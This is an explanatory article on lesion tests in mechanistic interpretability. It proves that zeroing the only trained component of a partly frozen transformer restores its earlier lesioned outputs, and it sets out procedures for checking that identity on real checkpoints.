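# Lesion tests of whether a trained network's behaviour depends on a named component

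## What it means to say that behaviour depends on a component

In a lesion test, a researcher switches off one named part of a trained neural network, runs the network again on the same inputs and compares the new outputs with the old ones. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its output from its weights and intermediate values. Researchers usually run the test to support the claim that some behaviour "depends on" the part. That phrase can mean at least four things, and one lesion result rarely supports all of them.

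The word *lesion* comes from medicine, by way of the Latin *laesio*, meaning injury. Neurologists classify brain lesions by location because damage in different places produces different deficits. In the nineteenth century the French physiologist Pierre Flourens deliberately removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed what the animals could no longer do. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) applied the same procedure to two image-recognition networks, and also retrained the damaged networks to see whether they recovered. A researcher can't restore an animal's tissue but can restore part of a network by undoing a line of code, and so can run the same input through the network with and without that part any number of times.

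### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. A final step turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the logits are enough to determine which token ranks highest.

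Between input and logits, the network has a list of numbers at each position in the text, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so a later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

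The components that add to the stream are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. It scores the current position and the earlier ones for relevance, takes a weighted mix of what the stream holds there, and adds a transformed version of that mix at the current position. One set of learned weights determines which positions the head draws from, and another determines what it copies. An MLP layer processes each position separately, passing the numbers there through a wide nonlinear layer and adding the result. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

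Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out what follows from all this adding. The stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the parts have contributed so far. If the network has n parts, its final state r at a given position is

r = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where e is the embedding and cᵢ is whatever part i added. The last operation, the unembedding, computes the logit of each token t as a weighted sum of the numbers in r:

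logit(t) = uₜ · r + bₜ

Here uₜ is a learned list of weights for token t and bₜ is a constant. Each part cᵢ therefore contributes uₜ · cᵢ directly to the logit of every token t.

Most transformers also apply layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer's computation and again before the unembedding. The logit equation then needs a correction for this rescaling. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 normalisation steps from a GPT-2-sized network before testing it, so both equations hold for that network without correction.

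A part's term in the sum can differ from the effect of removing that part, because later parts compute their contributions from a stream that already contains the earlier ones. Removing c₁ therefore usually changes c₂ and everything else downstream. Removing an early part has a direct effect on the logits and an indirect effect, which can be larger, through every later part that used its output.

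### Components, edges and circuits

From here on, a component is a named part of the network whose output is added to the residual stream: an attention head, an MLP layer, or a module attached after the original training. Researchers also divide networks in other ways. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied models with 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP layers, or 229,376 to 350,208 units when they counted each MLP neuron separately. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that the usefulness of any such division is an empirical hypothesis, which experiments can refute. Whole heads and MLP layers are a convenient place to start, but a result about them may not carry over to finer units.

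An edge is a connection from one component's output to another component's input. Since every output goes into the shared stream, a component can influence any later one. Deleting an edge is more selective than removing a component. If a researcher deletes the edge from the first MLP layer to one head in layer 7, that head computes its output from a stream that lacks the MLP layer's contribution, while all the other components still receive that contribution. The embedding and the logits are the two ends of the graph, so an edge can also run from the embedding to a component, or from a component directly to the logits.

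A circuit is a subset of a network's components and the edges between them. To test a circuit, the researcher runs the network with every other edge ablated, which means replacing the value that edge carried with a substitute. If the circuit alone still produces the behaviour, it is a candidate explanation of how the network produces it.

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A researcher who wants to change an existing network in a limited way can freeze most of its weights, so that training leaves them exactly as they were, and keep only the rest trainable. Somani did this with the GPT-2-sized network, training only weights inside selected attention heads. An earlier round of training set the frozen weights, and they still perform the same computations as before.

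### The running example: quote closing

The quote that closes a Python string must match the one that opened it, so the string in `print("hello` has to close with a double quote rather than a single one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) includes this choice in a set of 20 small Python tasks, with prompts that differ only in the opening quote. The task suits lesion work because a person can state the whole algorithm in a few words: find the opening quote and copy its type.

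Gao and colleagues also found a circuit that works roughly this way, in a network they had trained with most of its weights held at zero. The earliest MLP layer puts two signals into the stream at the opening quote, one marking that a quote is there and the other giving its type. An attention head in layer 10 then uses the first signal to find the quote's position and copies the second to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, counting single neurons and single channels of the stream as nodes.

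Somani took the same task to the GPT-2-sized network and fixed two conventions for judging it. One concerns the output. The network has logits for tens of thousands of tokens, but the task asks only about two of them, so only those two get compared. If T is the set of candidate tokens and Fₜ(x) is the logit that a network or circuit F gives to token t on input x, the projected decision is

d(F, x) = the t in T with the largest Fₜ(x)

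Suppose the logits after `print("hello` are 6.0 for a comma, 4.1 for a double quote and 3.3 for a single quote. With all tokens allowed, the network would write a comma. The projected decision compares only the two quotes, so it is the double quote, and the prompt counts as correct. This makes the question narrow enough to settle, but it ignores everything else the network might have written.

The other convention is to declare a domain, which is a fixed list of the inputs that a claim covers. Somani's has 1,280 prompts, half of them needing each kind of quote. Because the list is finite, a computer can check every prompt to test the claim that the circuit is right on all of them. An earlier pilot set nominally had 128 rows, but these turned out to be 16 templates repeated eight times, so a perfect score on it was much weaker evidence than it seemed. In the 1,280-prompt set, a network that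 has lost all information about the opening quote and always answers "double" still gets 640 prompts right, so 50% is the baseline for judging a lesion result. The claim does not cover inputs outside the list, and Somani recorded a short synthetic input from outside the domain that serves as a counterexample.

### Taking a component out

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. The later layers and the unembedding need numerical input, so a researcher who removes the component's real output has to replace it with other numbers. Researchers call this replacement ablation, and three versions of it are in common use.

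Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero at every position. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for example, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on another input, drawn at random.

All three can be applied to single edges as well as to whole components. From here on, a lesion means a zero ablation of a component's entire contribution. The researcher sets one cᵢ in the sum above to zero and recomputes everything after it. Some papers use the term slightly differently. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), for example, describes setting chosen weights to zero, which may not completely remove any one component's contribution.

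### Four claims that a lesion might support

Suppose a researcher has trained a component, lesioned it, and now wants to say that quote closing depends on it. The sentence could mean any of these:

(a) Whatever the training added to the network passes through the component.

(b) The full network needs the component in order to close quotes correctly.

(c) The component is a module: it serves quote closing and not other behaviours.

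(d) The circuit that contains the component is the smallest one that works.

The four claims require different comparisons. Claim (a) is about the network's history, so testing it means comparing the lesioned network with the network before the training. Testing claim (b) means comparing the lesioned network with the intact one on the task itself. Claim (c) requires tests on other tasks, to see whether the same lesion leaves them unaffected. Claim (d) requires tests of other circuits, because removing one component from the full network cannot show that no smaller circuit would have been enough.

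(a) and (b) are the easiest to confuse, but they can differ greatly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network already closes quotes correctly on all 100 prompts of a declared domain because of an old attention head. On a typical double-quote prompt, it gives the double quote a logit of 5 and the single quote a logit of 4. We then add a new module in the last layer, which at first adds nothing to the stream. With every other weight frozen, training makes the module raise the logit of the correct quote by 3, so the logits on the same prompt become 8 and 4.

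Zeroing the module returns the logits to 5 and 4, and the same happens on every other prompt, because nothing outside the module has changed. Training added only the extra 3, all of it through the module, so (a) is true without qualification. But the lesioned network still closes all 100 quotes correctly, so the decision does not depend on the module, and (b) is false.

The old head was doing the job before the module existed, so training did not build a way round the module, though a researcher who saw only the surviving behaviour might conclude that it had. Somani found much the same thing in the GPT-2-sized network, where an alternative route for most of the prompts predated the training in question.

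If the old head had been missing from the start, (b) would be true. The network would answer "double" every time and get 50 of the 100 prompts right. Adding the new module would raise the score to 100, and lesioning it would return the score to 50. That would be good evidence that the behaviour needs the module on this domain, but (c) would still be open. The module might mark opening brackets as well as opening quotes, in which case the lesion would ruin bracket closing too. Li and Subramani test for this separately from necessity because a component can be critical for one task only by being critical for every task.

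A network's behaviour can depend on a module even if zeroing that module would not restore the network to its state before training. If the researcher had left all the weights trainable, the finished network might rely completely on the module, but training might also have altered a dozen other components. Zeroing the module would not undo those other changes.

A lesion result supports claim (d) least. Somani tests a circuit by deleting its edges one at a time and checking that each deletion changes the projected decision on at least one prompt. Somani explicitly warns that passing this test does not make the circuit globally minimal. Each edge may be necessary within that circuit while a different circuit with fewer edges produces the same decisions.

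The sections below test the four claims in this order. Claim (a) comes first partly because it is the only one that can be established without an experiment. If training could change only the component, claim (a) follows from the way the network adds up its parts, and the resulting equation is the lesion identity.

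## Why zeroing the component must undo the training

Let φ be the frozen weights of a network and w its trainable weights, which all sit inside one component. Call the network M[φ, w], and let w₀ be the values of the trainable weights before training. L stands for the lesion of that component. The lesion identity is

L(M[φ, w])(x) = L(M[φ, w₀])(x) for every input x

The network from before training and the network from after training give the same output on every input once both are lesioned. Somani states this identity for a set of program heads, which are attention heads that use a fixed symbolic rule instead of learned weights to choose which positions they read. The training is calibration, which adjusts only weights inside those heads.

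The lesion appears on both sides of the equation, which matters if the component was already active before training. If the component added nothing at first, like the new module in the invented example above, zeroing it after training restores the earlier network exactly. Somani's heads already contributed something before calibration, so zeroing them removes that contribution along with whatever calibration added. The fair comparison is therefore with the earlier network with the same heads zeroed.

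### The proof

In the lesioned network, everything before the component has frozen weights, so a given input produces the same stream at the component before and after training. Training may change what the component computes from that stream, but the lesion replaces its output with zero, so the next layer also receives the same stream before and after training. That layer and all later ones are frozen too, so the logits are the same.

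In symbols, let s be the stream that reaches the component, which depends only on x and φ. Let c(s, w) be the component's output, and let G be everything the network does afterwards. Then

intact output = G(s, c(s, w), φ)

lesioned output = G(s, 0, φ)

The trainable weights w don't appear in the lesioned output, so changing w can't change that output. If a researcher trains several components, the lesion has to zero all of them together, because the output would still depend on the trained weights of any component left in place.

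The identity does not depend on the training data, the loss or the number of steps used to change w, and it would still hold if someone filled w with random numbers. The proof does not rely on a particular list of prompts, so the identity holds for every input the network can accept, and there is no need to declare a domain.

Training under these conditions therefore can't create a bypass, which is a new route that produces the behaviour without the component. If the lesioned network closes a quote correctly after training, it also did so before training.

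The identity holds however complicated G is, even if G includes layer normalisation. Normalisation rescales the whole stream by an amount that depends on everything in it, so in the intact network a change in one component alters the scale of all the others. But the lesioned stream is the same before and after training, so normalisation computes the same scale both times. The same reasoning applies to nonlinear MLP layers and later attention heads. Somani removed normalisation to make exact verification easier, but the identity would have held with normalisation left in.

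The proof assumes that the network is deterministic, with any random dropout switched off, and that its arithmetic is exact. The check itself must account for rounding on real hardware.

### A worked example

Let the input be a single number x. The component outputs w·p(x), where p(x) is 1 for half the inputs and 0 for the other half, so its average is 0.5. The stream and the output are

r = x + w·p(x)

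y = 2r + 1

Training moves w from 0.3 to 0.8. For an input x = 1 with p(x) = 1, the intact network outputs 2(1.3) + 1 = 3.6 before training and 2(1.8) + 1 = 4.6 afterwards. With the component zeroed, r is x, so the output is 2x + 1 = 3 both before and after training.

Now suppose that training also changed the constant at the end from 1 to 1.2. That constant is a bias outside the component, so the lesion leaves it in place, and the lesioned output is 2x + 1.2 instead of 2x + 1. The test fails by 0.2 on every input, as it should, because training changed something outside the component.

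A test can also fail when training changed nothing outside the component. Suppose the bias is back at 1, but the component's output is replaced with its current mean instead of zero. The mean is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 before training and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 after it, so the ablated outputs are 2x + 1.3 and 2x + 1.8, which differ by 0.5. They differ because the mean depends on w, the trained weight that the ablation was supposed to remove. Resample ablation has the same flaw. If the substitute comes from an input with p = 1, it is 0.3 before training and 0.8 after, and the outputs differ by 1.

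The replacement must therefore not depend on the trained weights. Zero meets this condition, and so does any constant fixed before training. A researcher could measure the mean of 0.15 at the start, store it and insert it after training, and the ablated output would be 2x + 1.3 both before and after training. Zero is the easiest constant to use here, though that doesn't show it is a good replacement for measuring a component's importance.

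### How real networks break the premises

The proof assumes that training changed none of the weights the lesioned network still uses, and that the lesion removes everything the trained weights produce. Both assumptions are easy to violate by accident.

Biases are a common reason that zeroing a component fails to undo the training. In GPT-2, the 12 heads in a layer share one output bias, a list of constants that the layer adds to the stream after combining the heads. If a researcher trains that bias together with one head, zeroing the head leaves the new bias in place. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) measures a similar failure in a small network that compresses 16 inputs into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them. With the compressing half frozen, further training suppressed one input in the reconstruction by changing a row of output weights and a bias. The score for detecting that input, where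 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.795 to 0.540 on average over 30 runs. Restoring only the old bias raised it to 0.658, restoring only the old weights raised it to 0.705, and restoring both returned it to 0.795. In runs that had also trained the compressing half, restoring the bias didn't help.

Some weights are used in more than one part of the network. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to turn tokens into embeddings and to turn the final stream into logits, an arrangement called tied embeddings. Training the logit weights for the two quote tokens as part of a readout therefore also changes how the network represents every quote in the prompt. The gains in a normalisation step, which are learned multipliers for each number in the stream, raise the same problem because all the heads in a layer receive the stream through the same step. *What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) tested ways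 of preserving a language model's old abilities by freezing all its attention weights and many of its MLP weights, but left the normalisation gains trainable. Training the gains may be reasonable when the aim is to preserve abilities, but the lesion identity would no longer hold.

Training also changes values that are not weights. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, keeps a running mean and variance of the data it has processed and updates them during training. In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) added new tasks to an image classifier. After training on the first task, they set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights to zero, briefly retrained the rest and then froze them. They used the freed weights to learn the next task. Zeroing those later weights again restores the first task's network. For this to work, they also kept the network's biases fixed, along with the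 gains, biases, running means and running variances of every batch normalisation step. They could instead have stored a separate copy of these values for each task, but a single copy that kept changing would have altered the network's behaviour on the first task.

Even weights that a researcher has deliberately frozen can move. AdamW, a standard training algorithm, updates each weight θ by the rule

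θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·mₜ − η·λ·θₜ

Here η is the learning rate, mₜ is a term calculated from the gradients, and λ sets the strength of weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero. Setting a weight's gradient to zero, a common way to freeze it, doesn't stop this decay. With mₜ = 0, the rule becomes θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ, so the weight still shrinks a little at every step.

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. They had added 32,000 tokens for Indian languages to an existing model's vocabulary and wanted to train only the new rows of its embedding and output matrices. Over 8,000 steps, the old rows, which were supposed to be frozen, drifted by about 4%. The model's score on HellaSwag, an English multiple-choice test with a chance level of 25%, fell from 71.5% to 34.0% over this training. Raj and colleagues attribute the drop to the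 drift, but the drift may not fully explain it, because their next run, on Indian-language text only, reached just 50.0%. The score returned to the original model's 79.0% only when they mixed in some English.

Their remedy was to copy the old rows before each step and restore them immediately afterwards. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to calculate the full AdamW update, including weight decay, and then cancel it for the protected weights. Either precaution applies to training a single attention head, because standard GPT-2 code stores the weights of all 12 heads in a layer in shared matrices, so a researcher can't freeze the other 11 just by leaving a whole matrix out of training.

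Finally, the lesion may be in the wrong place. Zeroing the hidden values of an MLP layer, for example, leaves the layer's output bias in the stream. *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019) describes an image-network experiment in which this choice arises. The experimenters temporarily zeroed filters, which are sets of weights that respond to particular visual patterns, and a batch normalisation step followed each filter. With a running mean μ, a standard deviation σ, a gain g and a bias b, a filter output of zero leaves that step as

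g·(0 − μ)/σ + b

Zeroing a component before its gain and bias are applied usually leaves a nonzero output that contains trained values. Zeroing the gain and bias too, as in one version of the experiment, removes the whole contribution. A lesion is safest where the component's output enters the stream, after all of its scaling and biases.

### The change made by training

When the premises hold, the identity also gives an exact account of what training changed. Let F₀(x) and F₁(x) be the intact network's output before and after training, and let L(x) be the lesioned output, which is the same both times. The effect of the lesion is the difference between the intact and the lesioned output, so

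F₁(x) − F₀(x) = [F₁(x) − L(x)] − [F₀(x) − L(x)]

The L(x) terms cancel, so the change training made to the output equals the growth in the lesion's effect. In the worked example, training raised the output from 3.6 to 4.6 on an input whose lesioned output is 3, so the lesion's effect also grew by 1, from 0.6 to 1.6.

The equation also holds when the later layers are nonlinear. Suppose y = r² instead of y = 2r + 1, with x = 1 and p = 1 as before. The intact output is 1.3² = 1.69 before training and 1.8² = 3.24 after, and the lesioned output is 1 both times. Training added 1.55 to the output, and the lesion's effect also rose by 1.55, from 0.69 to 2.24. In a language model, the equation holds for each logit and for the gap between two logits, such as the lead of the double quote over the single quote. It also holds for accuracy over a list of prompts. If training raised accuracy from 90% to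 100% and the lesioned network scored 70% both times, the lesion's effect grew from 20 points to 30.

If a component contributed nothing before training, its lesion effect afterwards equals the full change that training made to its contribution. If the component was already active, lesioning only the trained network can overstate or understate that change, because the result includes what the component contributed before training. The change can also be negative, as when training stops a component from interfering.

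### What the identity leaves open

None of this shows that the network's behaviour depends on the component. The old attention head in the invented example above already produced the behaviour before training began, which makes it what Somani calls a native redundant route. Freezing prevents training from adding to such a route but leaves the route itself intact. Finding out whether a network has one requires measurement.

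The identity also doesn't show what the component computes. Suppose a frozen head late in the network can already find the opening quote and copy its type, but multiplies the result by a number g in the stream, which is always 0 before training. We train an earlier component, and it learns to write g = 1 on every input. The network now closes quotes correctly. Zeroing the component sets g back to 0 and the behaviour disappears, so the lesion identity holds and the network does need the component. But the component has no information about quotes and only switches on the frozen head, which contains the algorithm.

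*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) describes trained parts almost as simple as this one. Training on maths problems adjusts only one list of numbers per layer, called a steering vector, while all of the language model's original weights stay frozen. Setting all the vectors to zero restores the original model exactly. The network adds the same vectors to the stream for every problem, so any part of the answer that depends on the problem has to come from the frozen layers.

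A steering vector's effect also depends on which layer it enters. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compares the effects of vectors trained at different layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two effects that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The effects from all layers except the last had similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, but the last layer's effect had a similarity of only about 0.21 with the rest. We should expect some difference, because a vector added at the last layer has no later attention heads or MLP layers to act through. The lesion identity would hold equally well for any of these vectors, so it can't be used to distinguish their mechanisms.

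Frozen layers can do much of a network's computation. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained only the embeddings and the unembedding of small transformers, whose internal weights were random and frozen. These networks learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division) with 100% test accuracy. Training the embeddings alone or the unembedding alone gave at most 1.2%. The trained part contained some of the solution, because the embeddings for the numbers formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks. But the layers that combined the two numbers kept their random initial weights.

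A layer's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. Aguilar observes that a frozen part of a transformer still takes its input from a stream that trainable parts can change. In an image network, where the connections from trainable units into frozen ones can be cut, Aguilar froze 70% of the units and compared a carefully selected set with a random one. The selected set preserved far more of the old ability than the random set when the connections were cut, but less when they were left in place. The lesion identity holds because the lesion cuts the component's connection to everything downstream. Once the component is switched back on, frozen layers may respond to it in ways they never did before.

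A program head's rule for choosing positions is fixed and readable, but the weights that determine what it copies can be trainable. A GPT-2-sized head has 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 of these weights, not counting biases. Somani also tried a calibration that trained only one multiplier per head. The identity holds in both cases, but a single multiplier can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what the head already writes. Training the full set of weights can change which features the head reads at the chosen positions and what signal it sends to the frozen layers after it.

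### Why a penalty in the loss is weaker

Instead of freezing the rest of the network, a researcher could leave every weight trainable and add a penalty to the training loss for getting the right answer while the component is lesioned. This discourages a bypass but doesn't exclude one. If a bypass adds a penalty of 0.2 but lowers the rest of the loss by 0.5, it still lowers the total by 0.3. A penalty may also weaken a bypass without changing any decisions. If it reduces the lesioned network's preference for the correct quote from 3 logits to 0.1, the lesioned network still chooses that quote.

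Somani tried this approach before turning to frozen weights. In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, ordinary training after the program heads were installed restored the behaviour by a route that bypassed them. Penalising the network for succeeding without the heads made each one important, but part of the mechanism moved into a later head. The small network needed penalties on the heads separately and together, in both the full network and the circuit, and a replacement for that later head. At GPT-2 scale, similar penalties reduced the lesioned network's margins without changing its answers.

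Mallya and Lazebnik added three new tasks to an image classifier trained on ImageNet. One of their baselines was Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in a network's responses for old tasks while it trains on a new one. With this baseline, the ImageNet error rose from 28.42% to 39.23% after the three tasks were added. In their own method, they set half of the weights to zero and retrained the rest, which raised the error to 29.33%. It stayed there as they added the same three tasks.

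Freezing has drawbacks too. Each new task in their network had fewer free weights to use, and the error on a car-recognition task rose from 16.00% when they added it first to 19.91% when they added it third. Freezing also can't weaken a redundant route that was there from the start, whereas a penalty at least pushes against it.

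## How to check the identity on a real checkpoint

The lesion identity is a theorem, but a test of it on a real network can still fail, because the theorem applies only if its premises hold. A researcher who applies it is claiming that a particular checkpoint (a saved copy of the network's weights) and a particular piece of code meet those premises, and that claim can easily be false.

If the lesioned network's logits on even one prompt differ before and after training by more than rounding can explain, the identity fails. The network, the lesion or the code running them then doesn't meet the premises. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the lesioned network could match on 1,280 prompts and differ on the next one. GPT-2, for example, has a learned list of numbers for each of 1,024 positions in the text. If every test prompt is shorter than 50 tokens, training could change the numbers for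 position 600 and the lesioned logits would still match on every prompt.

Hashing the frozen weights would reveal that change. The hash function SHA-256 turns any amount of data into a 256-bit number, and changing a single bit of the data almost certainly changes the number. If the frozen weights have the same hashes before and after training, we can be confident that none of them has a different value afterwards, including those that no test prompt uses.

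Matching hashes show that the frozen weights didn't move, but they don't show that the lesion removes everything trainable. If a researcher lists a head and its layer's output bias as trainable but zeroes only the head, all the frozen weights keep their hashes while the lesioned logits change. The researcher has to run the lesioned network to catch this mistake.

### The procedure

1. Fix the parameter split. List every weight that training may change and treat everything else as frozen, including stored values such as running averages. Check for shared matrices, such as tied embeddings.
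2. Hash each frozen array separately, and hash the list of test prompts too. Hash the numbers themselves, since saving the same numbers in a different file format changes the file's hash.
3. Lesion the component in the network as it stands before training, and record the logits of all tokens on every test prompt. Do this twice to make sure that the run reproduces itself. Record the unlesioned logits as well.
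4. Train the weights on the trainable list.
5. Hash the frozen arrays again and compare the hashes.
6. Repeat the lesioned run with the same prompts, batches, precision, software and hardware.
7. Compare the lesioned logits from before and after training, then the margins and the projected decisions.
8. Run a positive control. Remove the lesion and compare the network's outputs before and after training. At least some of them must differ.

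The margin in step 7 is the correct candidate's logit minus the highest logit among the other candidates. Suppose the lesioned network gives the double quote a logit of 4.1 and the single quote 3.3 before training, and 3.6 and 3.5 afterwards. It chooses the double quote both times, so the decisions match, but the margin has fallen from 0.8 to 0.1. If the logits had instead risen to 4.6 and 3.8, the margin would match too, and only comparing the logits would reveal the change. The identity requires every logit to match, so comparing only decisions is a much weaker test.

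Somani hashed every parameter outside the program heads before and after calibration, and reports that the lesioned network's margins and decisions stayed the same to the last bit. The published record includes a SHA-256 hash of the calibrated checkpoint and the hashes of all the frozen parameters. Anyone who also has the starting checkpoint can repeat the comparison in step 5.

The positive control catches errors that the other checks can miss. The hashes and the lesioned logits will match perfectly if a script loads the old checkpoint by mistake in steps 5 and 6, if the learning rate was zero, or if the code never attached the component. In each case the unlesioned outputs also match, so the control fails.

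A stricter test of the lesion needs no training. The identity holds for any values of the trainable weights, so a researcher can overwrite them with random numbers and repeat the lesioned run. Filling them with NaN ("not a number", the result of calculations such as 0/0) is stricter still, because almost any calculation that uses a NaN returns another NaN. If the lesion leaves even one trained bias in the stream, the logits will turn into NaNs. For this test to work, the lesion has to skip the component or overwrite its output rather than multiply it by zero, because zero times NaN is NaN.

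### What a failure points to

| Result | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Two lesioned runs of the same checkpoint differ | Dropout left on, or GPU operations that add numbers in a varying order |
| A frozen array's hash changes | Weight decay, a shared matrix, or a weight that the researcher forgot to freeze |
| A hash changes but the lesioned logits match | A change that the test prompts don't reach, such as one at a later position |
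| The hashes match but the lesioned logits differ, even in higher precision | A trained bias that the lesion missed, a stored value that nobody hashed, or a change in the code |
| The hashes match, and the difference in logits shrinks in higher precision | Rounding, perhaps because the two runs used different batch sizes or hardware |
| Everything matches, including the unlesioned outputs | A component that never loaded, training that changed nothing, or the wrong checkpoint |

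If the hash has changed, the next step is to subtract the old array from the new one to see how far the weights moved. If every weight has shrunk by the same factor, weight decay is the likely cause. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step multiplies a weight by 0.99999, and 1,000 steps shrink it by about 1%. Uneven changes suggest that gradients reached the array.

The checking code is also worth testing with a deliberate fault. If a researcher changes one frozen weight by hand and the hashes still match, the code has a bug.

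### Rounding

Computers round the result of almost every operation, so two formulas that are equal on paper can give different answers. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, keeps only eight significant binary digits, and between 256 and 512 it can represent only the even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256. As a result,

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

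Computing a logit takes a very large number of additions, which a GPU may group differently depending on the batch size, chip or software version.

The identity can still hold to the last bit. The two lesioned runs apply the same operations to the same numbers, so if they do this in the same order, they round the same way. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) claims bitwise equality for its system only when both runs use the same weights, precision, batch composition and kernels (the low-level programs that carry out each operation). Under those conditions, a researcher can fairly require every bit to match. One who accepts differences of up to 0.001 could miss a real leak of that size.

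Bitwise equality is too much to ask when two networks reach the same result by different calculations. Somani ran into this while removing normalisation from the GPT-2-sized network. By the end of that process, each normalisation step was just a fixed multiplication and addition, which Somani merged into the weights of the next layer. With a multiplier g, a constant b and next-layer weights W, the merge uses the fact that

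W(g·x + b) = (W·g)x + W·b

The two sides are mathematically equal, but in BF16 the merged and unmerged networks gave noticeably different outputs. Somani repeated the merge in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the networks in 32-bit arithmetic. The largest difference in any logit was 0.0000658, top-token agreement was 1.000, and the losses differed by 0.0000367. If no logit changes by more than that, the margin between two logits can change by at most about 0.00013, so only a nearly tied decision could change.

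This discrepancy came from the merge, not from a lesion, but higher precision is just as useful for diagnosing a failed lesion check. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller than those of BF16. At that precision, a difference caused by rounding should shrink greatly, while one caused by a changed bias will stay about the same size. If some tolerance is unavoidable, the researcher should set it before looking at the results. Somani required the merged network to meet limits on logit error, top-token agreement and loss before the work could continue.

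Somani also proved results about a small circuit for quote closing, using exact fractions, but the network runs on rounded numbers. The two versions' candidate logits differed by at most 0.0000000111. Somani acknowledges that this very close agreement doesn't prove the two match bit for bit on all hardware.

### Exact checks on added modules

Two 2026 studies that make no claims about circuits apply the same logic to modules attached to frozen models. In one, the researchers wanted to preserve the model's old outputs exactly. In the other, they needed to rule out a technical fault as the cause of a negative result.

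Tonmoy and colleagues worked with a 2-billion-parameter embedding model, which turns texts, images and videos into lists of numbers that search systems store and compare. If the model's outputs change even slightly, the stored lists no longer match new ones. To add audio without changing these outputs, the researchers attached a small adapter to each of the model's 28 layers and trained the adapters along with a module that converts audio into tokens. The adapters and module had 60.6 million parameters, about 3% of the original model's size.

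A gate controls whether the adapters run. It is open for audio and closed for text, images and video. When it is closed, the code returns each frozen layer's output before running any adapter calculation. Closing the gate therefore lesions all the adapters at once, which should restore the original model exactly. Tonmoy and colleagues deliberately skip the adapters instead of multiplying their output by zero, which would still run the calculation and could produce NaN, for example if an adapter's output overflowed to infinity.

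After every training run, they computed the largest change in any of the original model's weights, and it was always 0. They also encoded the same text and image inputs through the released checkpoint with the adapters attached and then removed, and the largest difference was again exactly 0. As a control, they opened the gate on audio and confirmed that the trained adapters changed the output. This control is needed because untrained adapters add nothing even with the gate open, so they would pass all the equality checks too.

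The researchers later trained another set of adapters for thermal images and loaded both sets together. They compared the text, image and video outputs with those of the original model, and the audio and thermal outputs with those of a model with only the relevant adapters. All five differences were exactly 0. In the control, opening the thermal gate changed the thermal output by up to 0.10 compared with the frozen model. They used only one input of each kind, so these comparisons cover very few of the inputs the model might receive. The claim about all other texts, images and videos depends on the weights being unchanged and on the code skipping the adapters.

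Thermal images reach the model in the same format as ordinary colour images, so the input doesn't determine whether the thermal gate should open. The program opens it only when someone calls the function for thermal images. The released code raises an error if someone tries to encode an ordinary image while the audio gate is open, but it lacks this check for the thermal gate.

Exact-zero checks can also miss bugs in training. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate values and recompute them when they calculate the gradients. If the gate closes before this recomputation, the adapters are left out of it and their gradients are wrong. The original weights don't change, so the equality checks still pass. Tonmoy and colleagues keep the gate open through both the original computation and the recomputation, and they wrote a test that closes it early to confirm that the program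 stops with an error.

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, asked whether a small code-writing model with frozen weights could use the errors in its own failed programs. İşcan trained one adapter on 1,964 examples, each pairing a task and a failed program with the resulting error, and a placebo adapter on the same material with the errors shuffled between tasks. The model then attempted 40 tasks it had previously struggled with, making four attempts per task with each adapter and four with neither, 480 programs in all. It passed the public tests on 8 tasks with the real adapter, 10 with the placebo and 8 with no adapter.

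The result could have looked much the same if the real adapter had never loaded, so İşcan specified a check in advance. With the same random seed, switching the adapter on had to change the model's output, and switching it off had to restore the original output byte for byte. İşcan used SHA hashes to confirm the restoration, and the check passed. The main experiment could not have shown whether the adapter had loaded. It used different seeds with and without the adapter, so the programs would probably have differed even if the adapter had done nothing.

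Exact restoration is possible because this kind of adapter leaves the original weights alone. For a frozen weight matrix W, the model uses

W′ = W + 2BA

where B and A are small trained matrices. Switching the adapter off drops 2BA from the calculation. If the code had instead added the update to W and subtracted it later, rounding might have left W slightly different. In BF16, adding 1 to 256 and then subtracting 1 gives 255.

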